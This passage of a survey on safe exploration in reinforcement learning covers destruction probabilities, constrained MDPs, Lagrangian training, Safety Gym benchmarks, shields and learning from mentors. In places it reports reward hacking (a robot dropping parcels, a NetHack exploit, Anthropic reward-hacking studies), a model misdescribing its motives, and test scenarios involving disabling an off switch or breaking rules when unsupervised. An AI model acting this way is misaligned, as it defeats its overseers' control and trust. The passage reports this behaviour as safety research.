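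Suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts at such a plan is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, this falls below 1 per cent after 459 attempts, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. The agent can escape destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

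The same holds for any other event, including harm to people. For example, the agent eventually causes a fire at the depot unless opportunities to cause one stop recurring. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that approach optimal behaviour only on average over time. One such agent uses a form of Thompson sampling in which it repeatedly samples a possible environment and acts as if it were the real one, for longer and longer stretches.

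### Why a real agent need not try everything

The theorem depends on the agent being prepared for every computable world. A world in which the tenth plunge into the canal brings endless reward is computable, but nobody has a reason to believe in it. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he gave up any guarantee of finding the best possible way to live.

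An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability can stop exploring. In one example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown moment, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to this moment never coming and 1/4 to it having already come, and it discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the moment never comes rises to 102/103. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0.

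Such an agent may stop exploring too early and miss an opportunity. It may also take a fatal risk if its starting probabilities are wrong. Weighing worlds by probability removes the need to repeat every dangerous act forever, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

Prior knowledge can rule out many dangers without any trials. Amodei and colleagues give the example of choosing between buying a tiger and buying a book about tigers, where very little knowledge is enough to identify the safer way to learn. An agent can also be uncertain about reward but not about harm. If the delivery robot has a map that reliably marks rivers and steps, it can avoid streets that would destroy it even when it can't predict how long the others take. Exploring the safe streets for speed then carries little irreversible risk, however many trips it takes.

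Without that knowledge, Saunders and colleagues point out, an agent that learns directly from reward will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. A harmless near miss can give enough warning, but Plaut and colleagues note that knowledge transfers less reliably between less similar situations. Designers can also build in safeguards, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues consider this workable when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubt that anyone could list every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid.

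### Coherent exploration and random jitter

Amodei and colleagues also warned that methods that explore coherently over long periods could do more harm than random actions. This is probably because coherent exploration takes the learner far from where it started, which is also why deep exploration is efficient, while random steps mostly cancel out. After 100 random steps left or right, a robot is typically about 10 steps from where it started, whereas one that keeps going in the same direction is 100 steps away. A cliff 50 steps away is mainly a danger to the robot that keeps going. In Deep Sea, likewise, an optimistic learner soon sets off the bomb if the chest contains one, while a learner that acts at random hardly ever reaches the chest.

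López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, measured how far noise alone moved a simulated robot arm in runs of 50 steps. When the noise was independent at every step, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm. With strongly correlated noise, which tends to keep pushing in the same direction, the average was 61.4 cm. They caution that correlated noise can drive a robot into the limits of its workspace.

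But correlated noise also reduced jerk, a measure of how abruptly the commands change, by a factor of 19. Independent noise makes a real robot shake, and Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) report in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the shaking can lead to poor exploration or even damage. In four simulated tasks, López and Cruz found that strongly correlated noise cut jerk to about a third and made learning slightly more efficient overall. They recommend it for robots, though they did not measure damage. Which kind of exploration is more dangerous therefore depends on whether the harm comes from reaching distant states or from the movements themselves.

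Another advantage of random exploration is that engineers can check it in parts. For an ε-greedy robot, they can check separately whether its usual policy is safe and whether occasional random actions are tolerable in its surroundings. An entropy or novelty bonus trains a single policy to both explore and exploit, so there may be no exploration-free policy to check.

### Harm that reward reinforces

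Exploration can also do harm by finding a loophole in the reward. Suppose the depot records a parcel as delivered whenever the robot's hatch opens within ten metres of the address. One day the robot opens the hatch too early and drops a parcel in the road. This loses one parcel but earns a reward of 1, so training makes the robot more likely to do it again. Eventually the robot may drop every parcel in the road. The *NetHack* agent that took a hallucinogenic drug to make the Oracle's symbol appear found the same kind of loophole.

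The formula 1 − (1 − q)^N also gives the chance of finding a loophole within N rollouts, where q is the chance that a single rollout finds it. Once training rewards the first exploit, q rises, so the next group of rollouts is more likely to contain another.

Amodei and colleagues treat the two kinds of harm as separate problems. Reward hacking comes from a wrong objective, while unsafe exploration can happen even when the objective is right. The two problems also need different remedies, since blocking deadly streets would not stop the robot from dropping parcels in the road. Even with a perfect reward, it could still drive into a river the first time it saw one.

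In *Exploring safe exploration*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger criticises the usual definition of safe exploration as avoiding "accidental mistakes". The definition covers most of AI safety if an accident is any failure the engineer did not intend. Defining accidents by what the model did not intend makes sense only if the model has intentions, and avoiding such accidents would just make it more capable. Rohin Shah replied that the engineer's point of view works well for current systems, where the aim might be to train a self-driving car without any collisions.

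Hubinger distinguishes exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. A robot that stops to read a street map explores within an episode, and ordinary training encourages this because it helps the current delivery. A robot that tries a street that may be a poor route, to collect data for later training, explores across episodes. Designers have to add an incentive for this, which can conflict with the reward in the current episode. Hubinger sees current research on safe exploration as an attempt to reduce this conflict. Aray, who worked on the Safety Gym test environments, replied that episode boundaries will probably disappear, since people learn without them, and that the two kinds of exploration will then merge. He also expected no sharp line between accidents and acceptable behaviour, because a robot arm should avoid wear as well as collisions with the table.

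Hubinger is also concerned that exploration may make an agent better at pursuing a goal without helping it learn whether the goal is right. Suppose all the robot's customers during training had green doors, and it learned to look for green doors instead of customers. In a new town, exploring would help it find green doors more quickly, but it would have no reason to test whether it should be looking for them. It would therefore get better at delivering parcels to the wrong people.

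Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, apply a similar idea to language models, arguing that reinforcement learning explores motivations as well as actions. By a motivation they mean a general pattern inside the model that affects its behaviour across many situations. Reward depends on what the model does, so motivations that lead to the same actions earn the same reward. For example, a model may exploit a faulty test while trying to help with a task it treats as confusing, or while trying to cheat the test. Reinforcing the first attempt might lead to different behaviour elsewhere than reinforcing the second.

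Riché and colleagues rely partly on experiments by Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit flawed rewards also behaved worse on unrelated tests. Inoculation prompts, which present the exploit as permitted during training, changed how the behaviour spread to new situations even when the model behaved the same in training. Riché and colleagues therefore propose shaping how a model understands its actions during training, for example through prompts or by discarding some attempts. Because this need not block high-reward actions, training might put less pressure on the model to get around it.

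They acknowledge that none of the experiments cleanly separates the effect of motives from that of actions. A model might also learn to describe its motives as good while something else determines its behaviour. An agent's motives make no difference to the harm done by its first irreversible mistake.

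## Exploring within safety limits, and what the limits cost

A reward for delivering parcels on time gives the delivery robot no reason to slow down near pedestrians. Its designers could subtract a penalty for every collision, but they would have to guess how large it should be. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe exploration, it warned that a self-driving car with a fixed fine per collision may earn more by driving recklessly if the pay per trip is high enough. Designers can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm find the penalty that achieves it.

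### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP adds a cost to each action in each state, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit B on the total. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ B,

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward per episode and V_c(π) the expected total cost.

Because the limit applies to an expected value, it can permit disasters if they are rare enough. Suppose the only cost is 1 for destroying the robot, and the limit B is 0.01. A policy that destroys the robot in one of every 100 episodes on average meets this limit, but the robot has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 episodes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects the formulation for safety-critical systems for this reason and requires the probability of failure to be zero.

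### The Lagrangian method

The standard way to train in a constrained MDP is to adjust the fine, λ, during training. It starts with λ = 0 or some other guess and repeats three steps:

1. Change the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.
2. Run a batch of episodes with the new policy and measure the average cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + α × (measured cost − B), or with 0 if that is negative. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

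Suppose a shortcut through a busy square delivers 20 more parcels on time per 100 deliveries than the long way round. It also causes ten collisions per 100 deliveries, while the long way causes none, and the limit is two. The shortcut is worth taking while λ is below 2. With α = 0.05 and batches of 100 deliveries, λ rises by 0.4 after each batch on the shortcut and falls by 0.1 after each batch on the long way.

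| Batch | λ | Route | Collisions per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 to 1.6 | shortcut | 10 |
| 6 | 2.0 | long way | 0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | shortcut | 10 |
| 8 to 11 | 2.3 to 2.0 | long way | 0 |
| 12 | 1.9 | shortcut | 10 |

The robot causes 50 collisions in its first 500 deliveries, although the limit allows only ten. From batch 7 onwards it takes the shortcut in one batch out of five, which averages two collisions per 100 deliveries, exactly the limit. The robot had to break the limit before it learned to keep it, because λ rises only after collisions happen. Starting with λ = 2 would have avoided most of the early collisions, but choosing that value would have required already knowing roughly the right fine.

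A neural network's policy changes more gradually than this robot's, but it can also swing back and forth. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms in its comparison struggled to find a consistently safe policy because they oscillated near the limit. A variant called PID Lagrangian uses a standard engineering controller that also takes account of how large the current excess is and how fast the cost is changing, so λ responds sooner.

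### Safety Gym and its successors

Safety Gym let researchers compare such methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered room, and each collision with the clutter added to its cost. There were three robots (a simple one called Point, a car and a four-legged walker), and each task had two levels of difficulty. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected more training to move into the real world, where mistakes during learning matter, because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate.

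In 2019 OpenAI found the simplest environments easy and the hardest ones perhaps too hard for the methods of the time. Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a method designed to stay close to the limit at every update. This overturned an earlier result. OpenAI also compared the average cost over all of training, which includes harm done during training that the final policy's cost leaves out.

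Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, was still in common use in 2025. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) used, the robot incurred costs for touching hazards or moving them, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster benchmark with eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained seven safe methods, and ordinary PPO for comparison, for 500 million steps on each of the 24 versions. The table shows how often the final policies of six of these methods stayed within the limit, and how often each had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within it.

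| Method | Kept the limit | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO, PID Lagrangian | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| P3O (penalty grows after violations) | 71% | 8 of 24 |
| FOCOPS (limits the size of each update) | 83% | 6 of 24 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable but seldom earned the most reward. But the ranking by reward depends partly on settings. On the pushing task, limiting PPO to smaller policy changes per update raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. Learning from camera images was much harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even when it ignored safety.

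These figures don't show what happened during training. When Tomilin and colleagues examined four of the methods on the easiest level, P3O learned fastest on average but also exceeded the cost limit most. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to walk without exceeding a speed limit, all four final policies stayed within the cost limit, but three of the methods had exceeded it during training, P3O by an average of more than the limit itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit but barely learned the task. PID Lagrangian training exceeded the limit less than plain Lagrangian training on every task where either exceeded it.

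Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) note in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* that a learner with no initial information about its environment cannot be expected to avoid violating safety limits. Methods that aim to stay within those limits from the first episode therefore all rely on some prior knowledge.

### Growing a set of safe options

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from at least one option that is known to be safe and gradually adds others. It can try an option x if

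estimated safety of x − β × uncertainty about x ≥ the required minimum,

where β sets the level of confidence. UCB1 acts on the highest plausible reward, whereas this test uses the lowest plausible safety.

Suppose the robot's suspension has a dial from 1 to 10, set before each trip. The robot tips over if its stability margin, measured in degrees of tilt, falls below zero. Engineers know that setting 1 is safe and that turning the dial by one changes the margin by at most 2 degrees. On trips at setting 1, the margin is at least 6 degrees, so every setting up to 4 must be safe. At setting 4 it is at least 2 degrees, which extends the safe range to 5. At setting 5 it is only half a degree, which extends the range to 5.25.

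The method needs a safe starting point and an estimate of how quickly safety can change from one option to the next. If the engineers underestimate the rate of change, the robot may tip over at a setting that passed the test. If they overestimate it, the robot needs more steps to cover the same range, or stops before covering it.

In an MDP, the learner also has to reach the state it wants to test through states already judged safe, and be able to leave it again. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes why this has been hard to do at scale. SafeOpt usually ignores the sequence of states and handles only a few adjustable parameters. A 2017 extension to continuous states has guarantees for safety and final performance, but it needs people to reset the system by hand at every step. Methods for small MDPs with discrete states require too much computation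 in larger ones.

### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel, who criticised the assumption that every environment is ergodic, defined safety as being able to return to the starting state. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities, as in posterior sampling. It may follow an exploratory policy only if it could afterwards return with at least a chosen probability. Finding the best such policy is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of policies that are guaranteed to meet the condition.

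The robot doesn't need a list of dangers to meet this condition. If it can't be confident of climbing back up a muddy bank, it stays at the top. But its starting belief about the transitions must be sound, because a robot that wrongly believes it can climb mud will drive down.

Requiring that a robot always be able to return doesn't prevent all harm. The robot can knock somebody over and still drive home, so the harm has to be included in the state or limited separately. The requirement can also block useful irreversible moves, such as taking a one-way ferry to a district where the robot would do better.

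### Shields and safety filters

A shield checks every action before the learner carries it out and replaces any that could lead to failure. It has to intervene while failure can still be avoided. For example, if a robot can't brake on an icy hill above a canal, the shield has to stop it at the top, because by the last metre before the water it is too late.

Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which engineers compute from a simplified model with finitely many states, from safety filters, which work on the original and often continuous states. To build either, designers need to know in advance which states count as failures and at least the worst that each action might do. They can then work out a set of states in which the robot can stay safe forever, and block any action that might take it outside that set.

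Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the performance a learner can eventually reach, although a common objection to filters is that they hinder learning and do lower it. A perfect filter, in their sense, uses the largest possible safe set and changes an action only if it could take the agent outside that set. To the learner, the filter is part of the environment, in which a dangerous action has the same effect as its safe replacement. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary MDP therefore also finds the best policy in the filtered environment. With the filter on, that policy does as well as the best policy that never risks failure. In their experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, filtered agents had no violations during training and ended with at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

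The theorem covers only the final result of learning, not the number of episodes needed to reach it. It also assumes a perfect filter, which designers can build only if they already know exactly where danger begins, and finding that out is the hardest part.

### Starting from a safe policy

Engineers often have a safe but mediocre policy, perhaps from a simulator or old data. SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, uses such a policy as a fallback. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the safe policy to the end. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over.

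Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has accumulated a cost of 6. It proposes a street, and in a nearly worst case the safe policy would add another 3 from there. The total is 9, so the robot may take the street. If the estimate were 4.5, the total would be 10.5 and the safe policy would take over. As the robot collects data, its estimates become less pessimistic and the safe policy takes over less often.

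Between episodes, SOOPER trains in a learned model of the environment, where dangerous experiments do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the safe policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned. Training therefore favours behaviour that earns more without triggering the takeover. A bonus for uncertainty leads the learner towards places where more data could enlarge the range of permitted behaviour.

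Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, while regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires a fallback policy that is safe under every model consistent with prior knowledge. It also requires the environment to respond smoothly to changes in state and action, with known bounds on how sharply its response can change. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so its safety depends on that disagreement being large enough wherever the model is wrong.

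They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The starting policy has to be safe as well as competent. When Tomilin and colleagues started safe training on a simulated arm from a policy that had learned to ignore cost, every method except FOCOPS ended up breaking the limit.

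### A better setting that the robot never finds

A safety limit may slow learning, or it may prevent the agent from ever reaching the best policy. As an example of the second, suppose the robot tips over when its suspension dial is set between about 5.5 and 8, where the suspension resonates with the cobbles, but is stable again from 8 to 10. Setting 9 lets it drive faster and deliver 95 per cent of parcels on time, compared with 70 per cent at setting 5.

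The robot can't show that setting 9 is safe. To rule out a fall there from four steps away, it would need a margin of 8 degrees at setting 5, but it has only half a degree. More trips at setting 5 would let it measure the margin more precisely but wouldn't increase it. Settings between 5.5 and 8 would tip the robot over, so the safety test correctly excludes them. The robot therefore stays at about setting 5 and delivers 2,500 fewer parcels on time per 10,000 trips than it could. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of trips, as it does for a greedy learner that settles on the wrong route.

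Setting 9 is safe, so the loss comes from the robot's lack of information and not from a conflict between speed and safety. A perfect filter would block the settings that tip the robot over and allow setting 9, so nothing would be lost. A filter based only on what the robot's tests have established so far would block setting 9 too. An engineer who knew that setting 9 was stable could solve the problem by giving it to the robot as a second safe starting point.

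### When the price is small

Some theorems seem to contradict this example. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call the drawback of a strict limit negligible, "a constant, T-independent factor", where T is the total number of steps. In each episode, the learner's exploratory actions may lose at most η in reward compared with a baseline policy, which the learner keeps updating from all its data. A good result later in the episode can't make up for an earlier loss. If each episode is one patient's treatment, this limit prevents the learner from concentrating its experiments on a few unlucky patients.

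The algorithm explores with UCBVI until its estimate of the loss passes η/2, then follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. It stores the state where it stopped exploring. In later episodes it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring from there. Several partial explorations together are equivalent to one full episode of UCBVI. If the algorithm started exploring afresh in every episode, it might reach the η/2 limit early each time and never test anything near the end of an episode.

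The price is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Leaving aside numerical constants and logarithms, the limit adds a term to the regret guarantee that is larger than UCBVI's main term by a factor of

H²√S/η.

With 20 steps, 100 states and η = 1 (the most reward a single step can give), that is 4,000. This compares worst-case guarantees, and the gap can be much smaller in practice. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the algorithm's regret levelled off at a similar rate to UCBVI's, with far fewer violations. In a simulation of HIV treatment, it earned about as much reward as ε-greedy learning.

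The guarantee also rests on two strong assumptions. Under every policy, the learner must be able to reach any state from any other within half an episode on average, which rules out traps. And taking any single action before following a policy must lose no more than η/2 compared with following that policy from the start. Xu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can't explore a state the baseline never visits. In the suspension example, a single trip at setting 7 can wreck the robot, which breaks both assumptions.

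Huang and colleagues reach their "nearly no additional" result for reward-free exploration, where the learner gathers data before it knows its goal. Their method, SWEET, needs a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin κ. It follows the baseline until it has estimated its cost accurately. After that it chooses, among all policies whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the limit, the one it knows least about. The number of episodes is at most on the order of

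(HS²A/M²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where M is the difference between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. This applies when the limit holds only during exploration and total reward and total cost are both at most 1. Without a limit, the guarantee is HS²A/ε². The number of states, actions and steps has the same effect in both formulas, which is what "nearly no additional" refers to. But suppose the limit is 0.1, the safest policy costs 0.02, and ε and κ are both 0.05. The formula then gives about 310 times as many episodes as it does without a limit. If the final policy has to satisfy a different limit from the one in force during exploration, the number can rise further.

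Experiments also suggest that agents lose more reward as the safety limit becomes stricter. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the cost limit for the Lagrangian method, lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. But a moderate limit can reduce reward only slightly. In one illustrative episode, an agent that steered around most of the hazards reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for an agent that drove straight through them.

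SWEET can gather data about dangerous behaviour because its limit applies to the expected cost. Its proof relies on mixing the safe baseline with the policy the learner is most uncertain about. If the baseline costs 0.05 per episode, a risky policy costs 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the learner can use the risky policy in one episode out of nine. Collecting the same amount of data about the risky policy then takes nine times as many episodes, but the learner can still use any policy some of the time.

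The same approach would find setting 9. If the robot is allowed to tip over on an average of one trip in 100, it can try an untested setting on one trip in 100, even if that setting is certain to tip it over. That allows 100 such trips in 10,000 deliveries, enough to discover that the high settings are stable, though the robot would fall on some trips at the settings in between. If even one fall is unacceptable, the robot can't take any of these trips, and it will use setting 9 only if it learns which settings are dangerous from a source other than its own trials.

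## Asking a mentor instead of trying

An engineer who once saw a robot tip over with its suspension at setting 7 can tell the delivery robot to turn the dial straight from 5 to 9. The robot then learns where the danger is without tipping over itself. Help makes an even larger difference in the 20-junction lock, where every wrong street ends in a river. A robot that guesses gets through about once in a million attempts, but one that can ask a guide who knows the way needs at most 20 answers, or 40 if the route is twice as long.

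A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the learner can ask to act for it or tell it what to do. The hard part is deciding when to ask. A robot that asks at every junction never becomes useful on its own, but it has to guess if it asks too rarely.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent prepared to try everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. It begins with a probability for every environment a computer could simulate and for every policy the mentor might be following, and updates these probabilities as it gathers data.

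The chance that Mentee hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn. It measures this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after a stretch of mentoring and its beliefs before. If V is the expected gain from a stretch of m steps, Mentee computes

min{1, η × V/m},

where η is a constant. The probability of handing over is a weighted average of this quantity over all lengths m. The average includes stretches that would have begun a few steps earlier, which makes it likely that the mentor stays in charge long enough to finish a useful demonstration.

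In a one-step task, the expected information gain from another trial of an option falls roughly as 1/n after n trials. If a route's on-time rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the first trip gives 0.28 bits of information on average. After ten trips, half of them on time, another gives about 0.06 bits, and after a hundred, another gives about 0.007.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, assuming it gives little weight to rewards beyond some fixed horizon. First, the probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. Second, its expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's, because it learns what following the mentor would earn and would change its behaviour if it kept earning less. Both results hold in the limit, and neither bounds how long this takes.

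Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, which gave a penalty of 30 per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than either the mentor or the three agents that explored for themselves. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps. A mentor that avoids traps can therefore be useful even if it is bad at finding rewards.

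However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. If it wrongly infers that an untested shortcut is harmless, it may take the shortcut to earn more reward, and the proof does not rule out that this destroys it. A later agent, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), follows a mentor at random, less often over time. As an extra safeguard for such cases, it also follows the mentor whenever its own estimate of future reward falls below a threshold.

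### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, leave reward aside and consider only catastrophes, by which they mean any irreparable harm. At each step the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

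μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

Multiplying the payoffs is much stricter than averaging them, because even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up over a long run. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in practice people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

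To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the answer from one situation in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them. They call this local generalisation.

This assumption is not enough. If the mentor could be following any policy, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on the worst task, even though the mentor never would. Suppose that each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, there are two actions and L is 1. The range is divided into 20,000 sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is always safe there. The other action is harmless at the section's edges but causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 at its centre.

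An agent with a million steps and 1,000 questions can ask about at most 5 per cent of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly about 475,000 times, with an average risk of death of 1 in 80,000 each time. Although each mistake is nearly harmless, there are so many that the agent's chance of survival is about 0.3 per cent.

### Act when the state is familiar, otherwise ask

A real mentor's policy is usually less arbitrary. If the mentor drives down any slope of up to 9 degrees and turns back from steeper ones, the robot has to learn only one number. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. If situations don't cluster too tightly, the class needs a finite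 VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied its policies are. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure.

The agent predicts what the mentor would do by giving each candidate policy a weight and lowering the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep these weights accurate. It also asks whenever the predicted action is unfamiliar, which means the mentor has not recommended that action in any situation within a distance ε of the current one. The table shows the robot using this test with ε = 1 degree, leaving out the random questions.

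| Slope | Predicted action | Nearest slope where the mentor chose it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | drive | none | asks; the mentor drives |
| 3.5° | drive | 3° | drives |
| 6° | drive | 3° | asks; the mentor drives |
| 12° | drive | 6° | asks; the mentor turns back |
| 11.5° | turn back | 12° | turns back |
| 9.5° | drive | 6° | asks; the mentor turns back |
| 6.8° | drive | 6° | drives |

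At 9.5 degrees the prediction is wrong, but the robot asks the mentor because the nearest slope where the mentor drove is 3.5 degrees away. Good predictions keep the number of wrong choices low, and the distance test keeps the extra risk of each wrong choice below Lε. As T grows, the agent uses a smaller ε, and the total extra risk tends to zero.

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret in this setting is the reward the mentor would have earned on its own path minus the reward the agent earns on its path. The regret of a robot in the river therefore grows with every parcel the mentor would still be delivering.

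The algorithm needs no changes. The agent never sees the payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. An agent almost as safe as the mentor under all these definitions must also end up in almost the same places. If its payoffs fall short of the mentor's by at most R in total, its total reward is at most (T + 1)R below the mentor's. Because R shrinks as T grows, the average shortfall per step tends to zero.

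### An advisor who is safe but not skilled

These agents learn to match the mentor and don't use reward. Kosoy aims for the best possible policy, in a setting she calls delegative reinforcement learning. Her advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action in each state with at least some small probability. An advisor who picks streets at random meets this standard if every street is safe, so a robot that always delegated could do badly.

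Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. As in posterior sampling, it draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under it for a while. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what it does.

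Ignoring constants, an agent that plans about T steps ahead has regret of order T^(3/4) and delegates on the order of T^(1/4) times. With T at 10,000, its regret is 1,000, or 10 per cent of the maximum reward, and it delegates ten times. With T at 100 million, its regret is 1 per cent of the maximum and it delegates a hundred times. The constants can be large, though, and they grow faster than the number of hypotheses. The agent also has to delegate more often if the advisor rarely takes the best action. With two actions, lowering the advisor's chance of taking the best one from 10 to 1 per cent makes the bound on delegations about five times as large.

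### People who step in

An agent can't ask for help if it doesn't notice that it needs any, but a person can watch it and intervene. Saunders and colleagues had someone oversee an agent playing Atari games for four hours, then trained a classifier to imitate that person's decisions about when to intervene. Where the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. Penalties alone had not prevented them all.

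Saunders and colleagues concluded that the scheme would require an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. In a 2018 summary, they called keeping a human constantly ready to intervene "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms". One person would need nearly five working years to watch the year of play that random network distillation needed on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A classifier reduces this labour only if the person sees enough dangerous moments to train it, which takes longer when danger is rare. Suppose the classifier needs 1,000 examples of danger and the agent takes ten steps a second. Collecting them takes less than three hours if danger comes up once in 100 steps, but about 2,800 hours if it comes up once in 100,000.

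When robots learn in the real world with human takeover, an operator generally has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correct action, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). An earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, bases the timing of takeovers on how novel and risky the situation is, much like the familiarity test. *UniIntervene++* trains a separate agent to do all three jobs while the robot learns, but keeps human takeover as a fallback.

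### One-bit danger warnings

A person can sometimes tell that an action was dangerous without being able to explain why or what to do instead. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested what language-model agents can learn from such warnings. He used five small grid worlds and five text scenarios, such as migrating a database. Each had a visible reward and a hidden score that also reflected safety.

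The agent planned its actions and received one bit per step indicating whether the action had been dangerous. After each round of three to five episodes, it rewrote a short list of rules for its behaviour. The model's weights never changed. Two comparison agents received no warnings. One rewrote its rules using only the visible reward, and the other kept the same instructions. The table shows median hidden scores in the grid worlds over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

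| Danger | Safe policy | With warnings | Reward only | Fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner for good | 43 | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Disabling an off switch | 42 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Breaking a rule when unsupervised | 41 | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Going round a track the wrong way | 20 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Taking an item that makes later actions random | 44 | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With warnings, the agent usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds. In the box task, it learned that approaching the box from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. Reflecting on reward alone could make behaviour worse. On the race track, for example, the reward-only agent could start in the right direction and then turn round. The results for unsupervised rule-breaking varied widely between runs, from 17 to 41.

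False alarms did limited damage. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15 per cent on average, but by 59 per cent in the unsupervised task. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be more harmful.

But these warnings came only after the dangerous action. In one series of runs, the agent received two or three warnings in the first round in four of the five grid worlds. Late warnings are acceptable if the world resets or if they are about a near miss, but not if a robot is already in the river.

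### How many questions a harder task takes

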